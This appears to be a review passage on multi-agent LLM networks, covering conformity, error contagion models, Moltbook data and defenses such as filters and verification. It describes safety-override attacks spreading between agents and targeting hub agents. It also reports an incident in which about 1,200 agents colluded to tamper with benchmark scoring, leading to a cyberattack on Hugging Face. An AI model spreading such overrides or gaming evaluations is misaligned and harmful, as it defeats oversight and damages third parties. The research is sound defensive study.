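De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied whether a group can get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose on their own. One agent at a time reads a list of everyone else's opinions and picks one of two options. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, an agent chose the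 first opinion with a probability close to

½(1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))).

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning. When β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69 percent of the time, and a large group that starts this way becomes almost unanimous in favour of it. But if everyone starts with the second opinion, an agent switches to the first only 4 percent of the time it is asked, and the group settles with about 94 percent holding the second.

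A group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2, this limit is 0.27, so a group with a leaning of 0.3 would always recover. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95 percent of agents opposing their own leaning, the limit correctly separated the groups that got stuck from those that recovered.

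A temporary attack can therefore have a permanent effect. In the example, 20 stubborn agents that always support the second opinion are enough to convert a group of 50, and the group keeps that opinion after they leave. In one of De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 others. On a question about renewable energy, where the agents' own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

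De Marzo and colleagues call these groups misaligned, meaning only that each group opposes its members' usual leaning. The questions ranged from immigration to whether cats are better than dogs. The experiments do not show that agents can persuade one another to take dangerous actions that each would refuse alone.

### Errors in working groups

Agents that work together on a task can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also pass them on. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model this trade-off. In a network where every agent has *k* links, an agent that believes a false claim passes it on to

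*R* = *q*τ*k*

others on average. τ is how often it exposes each contact to the claim before somebody corrects it, and *q* is the chance that a contact accepts the claim. The error spreads if *R* is above 1.

Suppose each agent is right 65 percent of the time and takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its contacts. If their errors are independent, it needs 16 contacts to be right 90 percent of the time. With τ = 0.12, *R* is then 1.92*q*, so errors spread if agents accept more than 52 percent of false claims. If they accept a third, having 16 to 24 contacts each gives at least 90 percent accuracy without errors spreading, but if they accept two thirds, no number of contacts achieves both.

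Assuming that agents make independent errors is optimistic. At the correlation of 0.39 found among nine models, even an unlimited number of opinions is only as informative as about 2.6 independent ones. Agents this similar could not reach 90 percent accuracy by adding contacts, so beyond a certain point extra links would add risk but little benefit.

Adding links is dangerous in this model only because agents with more contacts send more messages. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages and divides them among its contacts, *R* is the same on every network.

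Niu and colleagues also tested groups of six Grok 4.3 agents, in which one agent made a false claim. That agent convinced an average of 0.67 contacts when each agent had two, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five, which is a third of its contacts in each case. But the instructions stated how reliable each source was, and the model always accepted the claim from the more reliable one. The experiment therefore confirms that more contacts mean more exposure, but it doesn't show how easily agents accept one another's claims in ordinary work.

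Other comparisons of network structures are hard to interpret. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests whether eigenvalue-based measures can predict how agents perform in a chain, a star and a mesh. One measure ranked the three networks perfectly by robustness, and another ranked them exactly backwards by accumulated error. With only three networks, a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) injects bias into groups of five agents. Densely linked groups vote on the final answer, while in stars, chains and rings one agent decides it, so a difference between these groups could come from the voting instead of the links.

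A diagram of the links between agents can also miss some of the ways they share information. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) points out that agents in a sparse star network may still see everything if they share a workspace. An error in a shared file can then reach all of them at once.

### Malicious instructions

A malicious instruction spreads in a similar way if agents obey it and pass it on. Niu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which an attack that overrides an agent's safety rules spread through a population of agents that met in random pairs. They also cite *NetSafe*, a 2025 study that found that the pattern of links between agents affects how vulnerable a group is to several kinds of attack.

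Unlike an honest mistake, which can start anywhere in the network, an attack starts where the attacker chooses. The results on committed minorities suggest that the best-connected agents are the obvious targets. Passaro and colleagues note that such an attack doesn't require hacking an agent or hiding instructions in a message, because ordinary agents whose opinions never change are enough if they occupy the right positions.

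### Evidence from agent platforms

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers data on a much larger scale. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts there received 97 percent of upvotes. A cascade could explain this concentration, but so could agents with similar tastes independently liking the same posts.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' later posts did not become more like their earlier successes than their earlier failures, so upvotes and comments appeared to have almost no influence on what agents wrote. This is consistent with the experiments on conformity, because an agent may ignore feedback on its own posts and still follow a majority it sees.

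These studies are observational. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) notes that a reply shows that two posts are connected, not that one caused the other. A controlled experiment would change what some agents see and compare them with the rest. Pierucci and colleagues describe such an experiment on a small simulated version of Moltbook. It varies the number of likes and the order of posts separately to find out which causes herding.

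Agents have also coordinated harmful behaviour outside experiments on social influence. Passaro and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that large groups of agents can organise themselves, but a single case cannot show how different links between the agents would have changed the result.

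### Testing one agent to predict many

Tests of single agents can predict a group's behaviour, but only if they reproduce the situations the agent will face in the group. The bias towards M shows up when an agent is tested with two failed games in its memory, but not when its memory is empty. Similarly, Baumann and Starnini's forecasts needed the number of contacts as well as the share that had posted.

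The number of queries needed to test every case grows with the square of the maximum number of contacts, because an agent with *k* contacts can see anywhere from one to *k* of them sharing a post. Memory, personality and the sender's identity would each multiply that number. Complete coverage is impossible for agents that use tools and write long messages, so developers would also need to test whole groups. Some of those tests should start with most agents already behaving badly, because a group that behaves well from a neutral start can still get stuck in bad behavior.

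### Moving the threshold

In Niu and colleagues' model, *R* falls when agents check claims in advance, reject false ones before repeating them, or correct themselves sooner. When each agent has 16 contacts and accepts two thirds of false claims, *R* is 1.28. If agents verify facts as often as they forget earlier corrections, half of them are protected at any time, and *R* falls to 0.64. Keeping a lasting record of corrections helps, because the protection fades when agents forget them.

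The number of filters needed also depends on where they are placed. In the star with 100 leaves, a filter at the centre that stops three quarters of false claims raises the epidemic threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. Putting the same filter on all 100 leaves instead has the same effect. Protecting the hubs therefore takes far fewer filters, but it makes the group depend on a few agents that an attacker will also want to control. Limiting how many messages an agent can send would reduce the hubs' influence directly.

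Cutting links is riskier. It slows an epidemic, but in a threshold cascade it can remove the contacts that would have kept an agent from converting, as in the example where going from five links to four lets one agent convert everyone. Baumann and Starnini also suggest changing what agents see. A platform could show the number of contacts that have shared a post, the fraction that have, or neither, and measure how each choice affects the spread.

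Removing the attackers does not free a group that is already stuck. But bringing it back can take far fewer agents than the attack did, because the agents' own leaning helps. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, 20 stubborn agents were needed to convert a group of 50 to the second opinion, but 3 that always support the first are enough to reverse it. This works only if the agents' own leaning is right and somebody notices that the group has gone wrong.
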